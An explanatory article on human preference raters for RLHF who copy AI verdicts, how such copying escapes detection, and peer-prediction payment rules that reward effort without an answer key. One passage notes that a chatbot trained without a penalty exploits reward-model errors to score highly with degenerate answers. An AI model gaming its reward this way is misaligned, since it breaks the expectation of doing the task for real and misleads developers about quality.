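# Keeping Human Feedback Raters Effortful When AI Assistance Makes Copying Easy

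## What are preference raters paid to do, and why can nobody check their answers?

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people, called *raters*, to compare the chatbots' answers. A rater reads a user's request (the prompt) and two answers to it, then picks the better one. That choice is a *preference label*, and the company or researcher who pays for it and sets the terms is the *requester*. Developers train their models on these labels, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They ask for comparisons because people cannot put a meaningful number on a paragraph of text but can say which of two paragraphs they prefer (Rawat 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*).

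Instead of reading both answers, a rater can ask an AI which is better and submit its verdict within seconds. The requester sees only the letter A or B, so they can't tell this rater from one who read both answers carefully. One proposed remedy is peer prediction, a family of payment rules designed for crowdsourced labels that nobody can check. These rules score raters by how their labels relate statistically to other raters' labels.

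### From a choice to a trained model

The standard procedure goes back to InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers, which produced between six and 36 pairwise labels. This stage used about 33,000 prompts.

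The work looks similar today, on a larger scale. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT users' prompts, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique several answers. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review. As quoted by ConductAtlas, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (the document a company publishes about a new model) lists "preference selection" among the jobs it buys through data work platforms. Some of this work needs specialists. Business Insider's *Inside the Unseen Operation to Turbocharge Claude Code* (2026) describes a project in which about 1,000 software engineers give feedback on Anthropic's coding tool.

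In the InstructGPT procedure the labels do not train the chatbot directly. They first train a *reward model*, a second AI model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. The link between rewards and choices is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The probability that a rater prefers A is then

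$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If they are equal, raters should prefer A 50% of the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, they should prefer A about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 95% of the time. To fit the reward model, the developer adjusts it until the formula gives the raters' actual choices the highest possible probability. This is the logit model, which economists use to infer what consumers value from what they buy.

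Next, developers train the chatbot itself. It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Rawat explains that without such a penalty, the chatbot exploits errors in the reward model and gets high scores for degenerate answers. No rater takes part at this stage, so a fault in the labels can affect many of the chatbot's answers. If raters tend to pick the longer answer without reading it, the reward model will score longer answers higher and the chatbot will learn to write needlessly long ones.

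Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the labelled pairs. It raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, relative to the starting model. DPO uses the same Bradley-Terry formula, so it needs the same labels and is just as exposed to careless ones.

### Why there is no answer key

A requester can check a cat-or-dog label by looking at the photograph, but most preference labels can't be checked this way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the ordinary example of one user liking a detailed answer that another finds too verbose. Neither user is wrong, and Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *How Humans Help LLMs* that preference comparisons typically have no "true label".

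Preference raters often disagree with one another. A rater who chose at random would agree with any other rater on about half of all pairs. The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group, who had not taken the screening test, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%. In *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, the raters had university degrees and had passed a qualifying test of easy pairs, but they still agreed only 67% of the time on average.

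Experts do not agree with each other much more often than hired raters do. When Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries of online posts for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time and their hired raters 72% of the time. They attributed much of the disagreement to comparisons that were "quite difficult and subjective". In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues agreed with their hired raters on 46% of summaries and 38% of a second task about sentiment, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. They wrote that the low agreement made quality control harder.

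Taste explains only part of this disagreement. When the summarisation researchers talked comparisons over, their agreement rose to about 95%, so a good part of the gap must have come from things that one of them had missed or weighed differently. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists ambiguous wording and differences of interpretation, as well as differences of value, as sources of disagreement. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) adds that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Some raters form a preference on the spot from whatever catches their attention, and some have no preference but must click something. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They grant that where one answer is plainly better, most disagreement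 is simple error. On harder pairs, though, a requester who sees a lone dissenting label cannot tell whether the rater has unusual values, misread the instructions, or never read the answers.

Liu and colleagues give several reasons why a requester can't identify a careless rater by waiting to see how the trained model turns out. The result arrives long after the labels, and it comes as scores on dozens of different tests. Most importantly, it reflects many raters' work at once, because developers pool each rater's labels with everyone else's and often with AI-generated data. With 40 contractors, the average one supplies a fortieth of the human labels. Stiennon and colleagues tried leaving out the raters who agreed least with others, and their reward model got no better. Those raters may have disagreed honestly, or the finished model's performance may have been too insensitive a measure to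 show their effect. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and a requester faces much the same difficulty.

The traditional check is to have an expert redo some of each rater's work, which is expensive here. Liu and colleagues calculated how many labels even an ideal inspector would need to tell a fully careful rater from one who guesses on some pairs. Three of the four preference datasets they studied required between 100 and 500 labels, because most pairs were close calls. The fourth, where one answer was usually clearly better, required far fewer. For a rater who produces 1,000 labels a week, a weekly check would mean re-labelling a few hundred of them. A company that can afford that many expert judgements could buy its labels from the experts instead, but it would then need a way to check the experts.

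### Effort the requester cannot see

Reading two long answers closely is tiring, and the rater does this work while the requester gets most of the benefit. Economists use the term *moral hazard* for situations where one party pays for effort it cannot observe and the other chooses how much effort to supply. The raters need not be dishonest. Liu and colleagues start from raters who mean no harm but get tired or lack expertise, and who drift towards answers that save effort when nobody measures their performance.

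Raters have a reason to put in less effort whether they are paid per comparison or by the hour. At one dollar per comparison, a rater who spends five minutes on each earns $12 an hour, and one who spends thirty seconds earns $120. Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing, but a rater who skims still earns as much as a careful one for less work. Stiennon and colleagues paid by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons a rater finished, and kept only raters who met minimum standards for speed and for agreement with the researchers. This again raises the problem of how much weight agreement deserves. They also usually collected only one label per comparison, to cover as many comparisons as possible. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, and the rest generally had no second label to compare with.

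Papers on payment rules describe what a rater knows in terms of signals. The *careful signal*, which the papers call the "high-effort signal", is the judgement a rater forms after doing the work. A *low-effort signal* is anything a rater can report with almost no work. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) use the example of students who grade one another's essays. A student can see an essay's length, neatness of formatting and number of grammatical errors at a glance, and can base a grade on those. In their simplest model, the low-effort signal takes no effort to get, is the same for everyone, and is unrelated to the essay's quality.

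An AI's verdict is also a low-effort signal, but a much more informative one. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) treat it this way in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, and allow that low-effort signals may agree with each other more closely than careful ones do. A *copier* is a rater who reports an AI's verdict instead of their own judgement.

What a rater gains by being careful may depend on what other raters do, at least under any rule that pays raters by comparing their labels. A rater's *strategy* is their plan for turning signals into labels, such as reading the answers and reporting honestly, or always picking the longer answer. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each rater, in which no rater gains by changing only their own. Everyone working honestly can be an equilibrium, but so can everyone being lazy. If every other rater picks the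 longer answer, a rater who reads the answers learns something that no other label reflects, and a rule that only compares labels cannot reward it. Gao and colleagues note that the lazy equilibria are usually less demanding.

### Three kinds of low effort

A rater who wants to avoid reading can answer at random, give the same answer every time, or copy an AI. Many will do this on some pairs and work honestly on the others. Zhang and colleagues call this mixture a *naive strategy*.

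Random answers carry no information, and a rater who gives them will agree with every other rater near 50% of the time, given enough shared pairs. They also weaken the preferences that a reward model learns. Suppose 80% of careful raters prefer A in a pair, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.39. If a quarter of the labels come from coin flips, A's share falls to 72.5% and the fitted difference to about 0.97, so the model still favours A, but less strongly. Liu and colleagues model carelessness only in this way, with an inattentive rater who tosses a coin.

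A rater who always answers A is even easier to spot. As long as the requester shuffles which answer appears first, the better one should be A about half the time, so several hundred A's in a row are enough to identify the rater without any comparison with others.

A rater who copies an AI's choices submits labels that vary from pair to pair, as they should. These labels also agree with those of careful raters well above chance, because the AI often makes the choice a careful reader would. Asking the same question twice exposes raters who answer at random, but it tends to make a copier look consistent. As Zhang and colleagues observe, software that detects AI-written text cannot help when the whole submission is one letter. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported dismissals among OpenAI's contractors, but the signs their reviewers look for include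 repetitive wording and odd punctuation, which a choice between A and B does not contain.

A requester has reason to object to copied answers even if the AI's verdict is nearly as good as a rater's. The requester could have asked the AI directly for much less than a rater's wage. The labels are also supposed to record what people prefer, and Zhang and colleagues argue that human judgement remains the standard for this even where an AI is more consistent. Where the AI's preferences differ from people's, copied labels bias the reward model towards the AI's. Unlike the errors from random answers, this bias does not average out as the requester buys more labels.

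### A running example

In an invented example, a requester has a long list of answer pairs. Each pair has a majority preference, the answer that most people would choose after reading both, which is equally likely to be A or B. The requester never sees the majority preference.

| Source of the label | What it does |
|---|---|
| Careful rater | Matches the majority preference on 80% of pairs, independently of other raters and of the AI |
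| AI verdict | Matches the majority preference on 75% of pairs |
| Two separate queries to the same AI | Give the same verdict on 95% of pairs |

The 20% of cases where a careful rater doesn't match the majority may reflect honest differences in taste as well as mistakes. "Independently" means that, once the majority preference is fixed, one careful rater missing it doesn't change the chance that the next one will.

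An individual copier who matches the majority preference 75% of the time is hard to tell from a careful rater who matches it 80% of the time, even for someone who knew every majority preference. Groups are easier to tell apart because copiers who query the same AI tend to miss the same pairs. Two careful raters both miss the majority preference on 4% of pairs (0.2 × 0.2), while two such copiers both miss it on 22.5%, since each misses on 25% and they disagree on only 5%. If the requester collects three labels per pair and uses the majority label, the result matches the majority preference about 90% of the time with careful raters but only about 75% with copiers, roughly what a single query to the AI would have given.

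## How often do raters rely on AI, and what does it do to their effort?

In September 2026 Cox reported that firms supplying OpenAI with contractors had fired several of them for using AI to do their work. He obtained internal documents and spoke to three contractors from projects that can involve more than ten thousand people. One said that colleagues use AI "all the time" and that it is the fastest way to get removed. One admitted using AI this way and showed Cox what they presented as their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

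The internal rules forbid contractors, including those who review others' work, to use any AI, even Grammarly or AI translation. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, odd punctuation and very fast completion. They are supposed to judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue, and to keep their reasons from the person they suspect, since a contractor who knows the signs can hide them. They may not use GPTZero or any other AI-text detector, because these programs "are not reliable". Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox spoke to, told him that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

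So some raters use AI even where the rules forbid it and the penalty is losing the work, but it's unclear how many. Cox's sources say "tons" of people were caught in a group of thousands, which could mean 1% or 20%. Even an exact count of dismissals would include only the people reviewers caught. It would miss anyone who copied only the letter A or B, and it might include a few people who simply write like a chatbot.

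A fourth contractor, who has worked for various AI companies, reported either ignoring the answers and choosing at random, or deliberately picking the worst one to sabotage the training. This is bad for the model, but a requester can detect this behaviour by comparing labels. In the running example, a careful rater agrees with another careful rater on 68% of pairs, with a random rater on 50%, and with a saboteur who reverses every careful judgement on 32%. A careful rater agrees with a copier on 65% of pairs, almost as often as with another careful rater.

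### Rates measured in written work

Researchers have estimated how often online workers use AI, but mostly for writing tasks. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) ran an early study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Around the start of June 2023, they paid workers a dollar each to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words. They chose this task because it is laborious for people and easy for ChatGPT. Forty-four workers produced 46 usable summaries.

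To estimate how many of the new summaries came from ChatGPT, the researchers trained a small language model to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from people's. They used human summaries of the same abstracts from a 2019 study and generated 320 more with ChatGPT, using the workers' instructions as the prompt. The classifier was right 97% of the time on abstracts it had not seen in training. It rated 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as more likely AI-written than not, and 15 (33%) as AI-written with a probability of at least 98%. The published estimate is therefore 33–46%, although with so few summaries the margins of error run from 20% to 61%.

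Veselovsky and colleagues also logged keystrokes, which gave them a partial check on their classifier. Five workers had typed their whole summary without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five summaries as human. GPTZero did much worse on this material, detecting only six of ten summaries that the researchers had made with ChatGPT. Their own classifier was accurate because they had trained it on hundreds of examples of one narrow task.

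The same three researchers and three others then studied workers on Prolific, a platform that caters to academic studies. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (Veselovsky and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) estimates that 33–35% of 161 workers there used AI, again for summaries and in 2023. To try to lower that rate, the researchers randomly split 720 workers into nine groups, each with a different combination of request and obstacle. Workers were either given no request, asked indirectly to use "your own words", or asked directly not to use AI. They also either faced no obstacle, saw the abstract as an image, or had copying and pasting disabled. The estimated rate was 27.6% with no request and no obstacle, and the direct request and the image together lowered it to 15.9%. The indirect request had no clear effect.

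Asking workers afterwards whether they had used ChatGPT identified only some of those who had. Of the 31 who left strong evidence, such as a piece of ChatGPT's web page pasted in with the answer, 11 admitted it. The obstacles also made detection harder. Veselovsky and Horta Ribeiro point out that a requester who disables pasting can no longer use it as a clue.

More recent figures vary widely. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, with about 50 people on each platform. They flagged respondents who copied text out of the survey and pasted outside text into it, those who pasted at least once per written question, and those who admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of respondents on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, although both groups had passed the same screening. The Mechanical Turk figure may partly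 reflect more serious problems than AI use. About 41% of those respondents came from closely related internet addresses, a possible sign of coordinated accounts, and some who said they had used AI may have been clicking at random.

The two Prolific figures, a third in 2023 and 8% in 2025, come from different tasks and methods, so they are not evidence of a decline. One task was summarising medical abstracts, a chore that AI does well, while the other was a survey, which asked for opinions that respondents already had. One study relied on a text classifier and the other on records of pasting. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports that 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers said they had seen AI-generated ones. That is a share of researchers rather than workers, and it depends on how hard they looked; among those with more than five years'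 experience, it was 60%.

When Xu and Malkin disabled pasting for workers on Mechanical Turk, the estimated rate of AI use fell to at least 27.5%, but 29.4% of the responses were now junk, such as a bare "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" to one about data policy. Some workers had apparently switched from using AI to giving careless answers.

### Why a single click escapes these methods

Classifiers and reviewers who look for chatbot style need written text to detect AI use, so neither can detect it from a preference label alone. Nearly two thirds of the 44 researchers who had seen AI-written answers had relied on style to identify them.

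Records of browser activity are a little more useful, but they depend on the worker pasting text back in. Xu and Malkin could catch people who gave an AI a screenshot of the survey, because those people still had to paste its answer into the form. A preference rater can photograph the screen with a phone, read the AI's verdict there and click, without pasting anything. Showing the text as an image was an obstacle in mid-2023, when ChatGPT could not yet read images, but now it can.

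The remaining signals are weak even for surveys. Suspected AI users made about as many mouse clicks as everyone else (72 against 69 on average). They switched browser tabs more often, but people also do this for innocent reasons, and a conscientious preference rater may do it to check a fact. Completion time is also unreliable. In the prevention study, workers who admitted using AI took 22% less time than the others, whereas Xu and Malkin's suspected users took longer, with a median of about ten minutes against six, though that difference could be due to chance. Dismissing the fastest raters will remove some who skim and some who copy, but copiers can learn to wait before clicking.

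Browser agents, AI systems that operate a web page on the user's behalf, remove even more of the evidence. When Xu and Malkin tested three of them in February 2026, Anthropic's Claude filled in text boxes without producing the usual keyboard events. Those missing events reveal the agent in a survey with written answers, but not in a task that consists of clicking, where nobody expects typing. However, Google's Gemini declined all 90 of its runs, and Claude declined all 30 in which the survey asked for answers without AI, while Perplexity's agent completed seven of its 30. An AI has much less reason to refuse when a rater pastes two answers into an ordinary chat window and asks which is better.

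People who use AI to write answers may not use it for multiple-choice questions. Xu and Malkin's survey had one multiple-choice question that tested whether respondents had read a paragraph. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered it correctly, but only 67% of the suspected AI users did, compared with 91% of the others. Xu and Malkin guess that these people had AI write the long answers and clicked through the rest themselves without paying much attention. The rate of copying among preference raters could therefore be much higher or lower than any of the published figures.

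A requester can ask raters to write a reason for each choice for a reviewer to read. This makes each label slower and more expensive to produce. It also doesn't show whether raters made the choice themselves, because they can copy an AI's verdict and then write an honest-sounding defence of it.

### When the requester supplies the suggestion

Some requesters deliberately give raters AI help, such as a suggested label, a critique of the answers, or a set of search results. Raters who use this help aren't breaking a rule, and researchers can assign it at random and compare raters who get it with those who don't.

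In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 online workers mark which themes from a list applied to excerpts from community conversations, including 200 excerpts from New York about health and vaccines. This task requires interpretation, as preference labeling often does. Some workers saw no suggestions. Others saw a line of tags from OpenAI's GPT-4, with or without a note that they came from AI, and the rest found GPT-4's tags already highlighted on the form.

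GPT-4's suggestions didn't save workers time on the New York excerpts. Workers spent 54 seconds on each excerpt without suggestions and between 66 and 79 seconds with them, though some of that time went to an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Workers who saw the suggestions chose GPT-4's tags much more often. The researchers took five workers per excerpt and calculated the share of GPT-4's tags that at least three of the five chose. That share was 40% without suggestions and 81–87% with them, depending on how they appeared on the screen. The share that all five chose rose from 8% to 38% when the tags were already highlighted.

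The task has no answer key, so we cannot tell from these numbers whether the labels got better or worse. The suggestions may have taught newcomers how to use a complicated list. They certainly changed what people in the conversations appeared to have talked about. The unassisted crowd applied one theme, basing a vaccine decision on data, to four excerpts, while a crowd that had seen suggestions applied it to 19. Schroeder and colleagues also graded GPT-4 against each set of labels. Its average F1 score, on which 1 is perfect, was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

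Testing whether raters follow wrong suggestions requires a task with known answers. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind used fact-checking. They built an assistant that searches the web, quotes evidence, reasons about it, and gives a verdict with a confidence level. They asked Prolific workers to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate, and showed different groups different parts of the assistant's output. The main comparison covers 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. Its verdicts on these sentences were right only about 60% of the time.

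| What raters saw | Rater accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Rater accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Clearly lower than with no help |

The full output helped most when the AI was right and hurt most when it was wrong, so it did not clearly improve accuracy over all 280 sentences. For example, if the verdict were right on 60% of sentences, a gain of about 15 points on those would be cancelled out by a drop of about 22 points on the rest. Evidence without a verdict, which left raters to decide for themselves what the quotations proved, was the only form of help that clearly raised accuracy when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

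The benefit did not last. By a later round, the pool of raters had more practice, and their unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence now made no measurable difference, and the version with reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters worse on the difficult sentences. An assistant that helps new raters could therefore lower the quality of the labels if the requester leaves it on as raters gain experience.

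Jain and colleagues got their best results by dividing the work between the AI and human raters. The AI alone was right on 87.7% of all sentences. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when the AI decided the cases where it was confident and a majority of unassisted raters decided the rest. It reached 91.3% when those raters also had the evidence. The gain came from raters who were right where the AI was wrong, and a requester loses that gain when raters copy the AI.

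AI help can improve preference labels too. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which used people and AI to build a large preference dataset, relabelled pairs from its human-verified collection in several ways. People working with AI matched the original labels more often than either people or AI alone, particularly on objective tasks where an AI with tools is good at checking facts. The original labels were the project's own, so this measures consistency with its earlier judgements more than it measures truth. Still, the result is plausible, because a rater choosing between two explanations of a tax rule will probably choose better after a person or an AI has looked up the rule.

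Written critiques can give raters evidence by pointing to a flaw they can confirm, but they also argue for a conclusion. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, warns that a rater "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation may always defer to it. Jain and colleagues cite CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques for human reviewers. It did better than individual people, but a person working with it did no better than the model alone.

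### Shirking and honest over-trust

Raters can end up with the AI's label through shirking or over-trust. A shirker accepts the AI's verdict to avoid reading the answers. An over-trusting rater reads both answers, sees that the AI disagrees with their judgment, and concludes that the AI probably knows better. Economists' remedies for moral hazard are aimed at the shirker, who would do the work if it paid, rather than the over-trusting rater, who already does it.

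Schroeder and colleagues' results look more like over-trust. Workers with suggestions did not hurry, and they failed simple comprehension questions no more often than the others. Both findings make it unlikely that many people accepted tags unread, although the questions were so easy that someone who read half-heartedly would still have passed.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) varied the incentives directly. They showed 2,784 people ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure supposedly from an AI, and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures to control the errors. Everyone saw suggestions, so the experiment can't measure how people would have done without them, but it does separate some of the reasons people miss mistakes.

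Some of the missed mistakes came from saving effort. Half the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's, and they let more errors through than the rest. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy hardly suffered. Half the participants were told that the most accurate 10% would get an extra £0.75 on top of a £1.95 fee, but they did no better than the others. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have been doing their best, or that the bonus was too small and too unlikely to matter. A payment that depends on every label might work better than a prize for a few, but no payment will help a rater who cannot recognise the error. Participants caught 82% of mistyped figures but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules.

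Participants' attitudes toward AI mattered more than their pay. Some had answered questions about AI and automation about a week before the task, and those with favourable views accepted more of the wrong figures and were less accurate. Participants again spent about the same time on wrong suggestions (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds).

In practice the two motives mix, and working conditions push raters towards both. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers. More than half of those whose tasks came with an estimated time felt it was often too short for accurate work, and 87% said they regularly got tasks they had not been adequately trained for. A rater in that position might ask an AI because they are in a hurry, or because they want to get the answer right.

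Honest over-trust is a problem for a rule that scores raters against one another because it becomes part of the careful signal itself. Suppose the requester in the running example shows every careful rater the same AI verdict on each pair, and each rater defers to it on a random half of the pairs and judges the rest themselves. Each rater's match with the majority preference falls from 80% of pairs to 77.5%, but agreement between any two raters rises from 68% to 74.5%. A requester who took agreement as a sign of care would conclude that the work had improved.

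## How can a payment rule reward effort without an answer key?

A requester who can't check a label against the truth can still compare it with another rater's label, and every peer prediction rule starts from this comparison. The hard part is rewarding agreement that comes from reading the answers without also rewarding agreement that takes no work.

### Paying for a match

The simplest rule, *output agreement*, pays two raters only if they give the same answer to the same question. Suppose raters label chatbot answers "safe" or "unsafe", 95% of the answers are safe, and a careful rater judges 90% of each kind correctly. Two careful raters match on 82% of the answers, since both are right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. A rater who reads nothing and always says "safe" matches a careful rater on 86%, because that is how often a careful rater says "safe". So a rater earns less by reading even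 when everyone else reads, and two raters who both always say "safe" match every time.

The rule also gives raters who have done the work a reason to lie. Unsafe answers are so rare in this example that a careful rater who judges an answer unsafe should expect only a 36% chance that a careful peer will say the same, so reporting "safe" is more likely to match. Output agreement therefore needs what *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) calls the self-dominating assumption, which is that whatever judgment a rater reaches, a peer is more likely to have reached the same judgment than any other.

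This problem affects preference labels less, because the requester can shuffle the answers so that A and B are each better half the time. In the running example, a careful rater who prefers A has a 68% chance of being paired with a peer who also prefers A, so reporting that preference honestly gives the best chance of a match. But two raters who always choose A match on every pair without reading the answers.

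### Paying for a good forecast

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) introduced the method that gave peer prediction its name in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, with online reviews in mind. If an eBay seller has an excellent record, a buyer who has a bad experience still expects the next buyer to have a good one. If pay depends on matching the next buyer's report, the unhappy buyer won't report the bad experience.

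Under this rule, raters report only what they saw. The requester turns each report into a forecast of another rater's report and pays according to how good the forecast was, using a *proper scoring rule*. This is a formula that gives forecasters their highest average score when the forecast matches their true beliefs. One example is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome.

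Miller and colleagues give an example in which a product is equally likely to be good or bad. Buyers have a good experience 85% of the time with a good product and 45% of the time with a bad one. A buyer who has a bad experience can work out that the next buyer has a 54% chance of a good one. Under output agreement, this buyer would report "good". Under the logarithmic rule, an honest "bad" produces a forecast of 54% good and 46% bad, which scores −0.69 on average. A false "good" produces a forecast of 71% good and 29% bad, which scores −0.75. The honest report scores better because it leads the requester to the correct forecast. The requester can add a constant to every payment so that nobody owes money.

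This rule has two weaknesses. The requester has to know the 50%, 85% and 45% to calculate the forecasts, and past data will give the wrong figures if past raters were lazy. Honest work is also only one of the rule's equilibria. If every buyer always reports "good", each scores the logarithm of 0.71, or −0.34, which is better than the average of −0.63 when everyone is honest. No buyer gains by being the only one to report differently, and nobody has to try the product.

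Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004) gets the missing knowledge from the raters. Each rater gives an answer and also predicts how other raters will answer, and an answer earns more if it is more common than raters predicted. Honest reporting is the best-paid equilibrium, but the proof requires the number of raters on each question to grow without limit. A requester who buys one to three labels per pair has far too few for the proof to apply. A later version works with small groups, but it pays the maximum to raters who all blindly give the same answer.

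### Subtracting the agreement that takes no work

The rules that researchers now consider for AI raters use the fact that each rater answers many questions. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed the first of them, for questions with two possible answers. It pays for agreement on a shared question, then deducts the agreement that the two raters' habits would have produced anyway:

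$$\text{score} = m - \big[\,ab + (1-a)(1-b)\,\big]$$

Here m is 1 if the two raters match on the shared question and 0 if they don't. The first rater labels a share a of some other questions "safe", and the second rater labels a share b of a separate set of questions "safe". The term in brackets is how often the raters would match if each chose labels at random with their usual frequencies.

In the safety example, a rater who always says "safe" still matches a careful peer on 86% of answers, but the deduction is now also 86%, so the score is 0. If both raters always say "safe", they match on every answer, but the deduction is 100%, so both score 0. Two careful raters match on 82% of answers, and the deduction for their answering habits is 76%, so each scores 0.06.

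Careful raters do better in the running example, where neither answer is more common. They agree on 68% of shared pairs and would agree on 50% of different ones, so each scores the difference, 0.18. A rater who answers at random agrees with everyone on 50% of pairs, shared or not, and scores 0. A rater who always answers A also scores 0. In general, if careful raters are right with probability p and the first answer is correct on a share s of the questions, two careful raters each score 2(2p − 1)²s(1 − s) on average. This score shrinks towards zero as one answer becomes correct on nearly all questions, even if the raters remain just as accurate.

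Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that it is an equilibrium for all raters to make full effort and report honestly, and that no other equilibrium pays more. This holds even if raters differ in ability, as long as each is more accurate than a coin flip when they try. Everyone answering at random is also an equilibrium, but it pays zero.

### Setting the payment high enough

To motivate raters, a payment rule has to convert a score of 0.18 into money. Miller and colleagues, like Dasgupta and Ghosh, do this by multiplying every score by a constant. This doesn't change whether honesty or lying pays more, but a large enough constant ensures that the gain from working outweighs the effort.

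Suppose a careful comparison takes five minutes and the rater values their time at $12 an hour, so each comparison costs them $1. The multiplier then has to be more than $1 ÷ 0.18, or about $5.56. With a multiplier of $6, a careful rater earns $1.08 per pair on average, which leaves 8 cents after the cost of effort. A rater who answers at random earns nothing. A rater who works on half the pairs and guesses on the rest earns 54 cents per pair for 50 cents of effort, and would do better to work on all of them. In the safety example, where the score was 0.06, the multiplier would have to be over $16.

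Actual payments vary a lot around these averages. Over 100 shared pairs, the careful rater expects $108, but luck will typically move that by about $28 up or down. The random answerer expects $0 and will finish above zero about half the time. Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that adding 1 to every score prevents negative payments without changing the incentives. With the $6 multiplier, though, this would pay the random answerer an average of $6 per pair and the careful one $7.08. A requester would probably prefer to pay a modest base wage and add or deduct the score over a long period.

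Second labels add to the cost, but a requester can buy them for only one pair in ten and make the multiplier ten times larger, as long as raters can't tell which pairs are shared. The average reward for working stays the same, but it depends on a tenth as many comparisons, so luck has a larger effect on each rater's pay.

A few trusted raters can get rid of the equilibrium in which everyone guesses. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that a rater surrounded by guessers can gain by working if each rater has any chance of being compared with someone who always works. The requester doesn't need to know who the trusted raters are. But the gain shrinks as the chance of meeting a trusted rater falls, and the multiplier has to be large enough to make the gain cover the cost of effort. If one comparison in 50 is with a trusted rater, a lone worker in the running example scores only 0.0036 per pair, so the multiplier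 would have to be about $278.

### Correlated agreement

A payment rule that subtracts chance agreement can go wrong when there are more than two possible answers. If one teacher gives an essay a 1 out of 5, a colleague is likely to give it a 1 or a 2. Two teachers who agree to report 1 whenever they think an essay deserves a 1 or a 2 will match more often, and subtracting chance agreement does not cancel all of the gain. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, looked for this pattern in 325,523 grades that students in online courses gave one another. The rule was safe for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more.

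Their remedy, *correlated agreement* (CA), counts two answers as agreeing if they tend to occur together. It starts from a table called the *delta matrix*. For each pair of answers i and j, the table holds the probability that two careful raters give i and j on the same question, minus the probability that they would do so on unrelated questions:

$$\Delta_{ij} = P(\text{first says } i,\ \text{second says } j) - P(\text{first says } i)\,P(\text{second says } j)$$

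In the running example, two careful raters both say A on 34% of pairs, both say B on 34%, and split each way on 16%. On unrelated pairs all four combinations would have a probability of 25%. The delta matrix is therefore

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0.09 & -0.09 \\ -0.09 & 0.09 \end{pmatrix}$$

The *sign rule* replaces every positive entry with 1 and every other entry with 0. Here that leaves 1 for AA and BB and 0 for AB and BA, which is ordinary matching. For the essay grades it would also put a 1 beside neighbouring grades, so the teachers would gain nothing by merging them. The requester then scores a pair of raters as follows:

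1. Choose a *bonus question* that both raters answered, and two different *penalty questions*, one that the first rater answered and one that the second answered.
2. Look up their two answers to the bonus question in the table of ones and zeros.
3. Look up the first rater's answer to the first penalty question together with the second rater's answer to the other one, and subtract the result.

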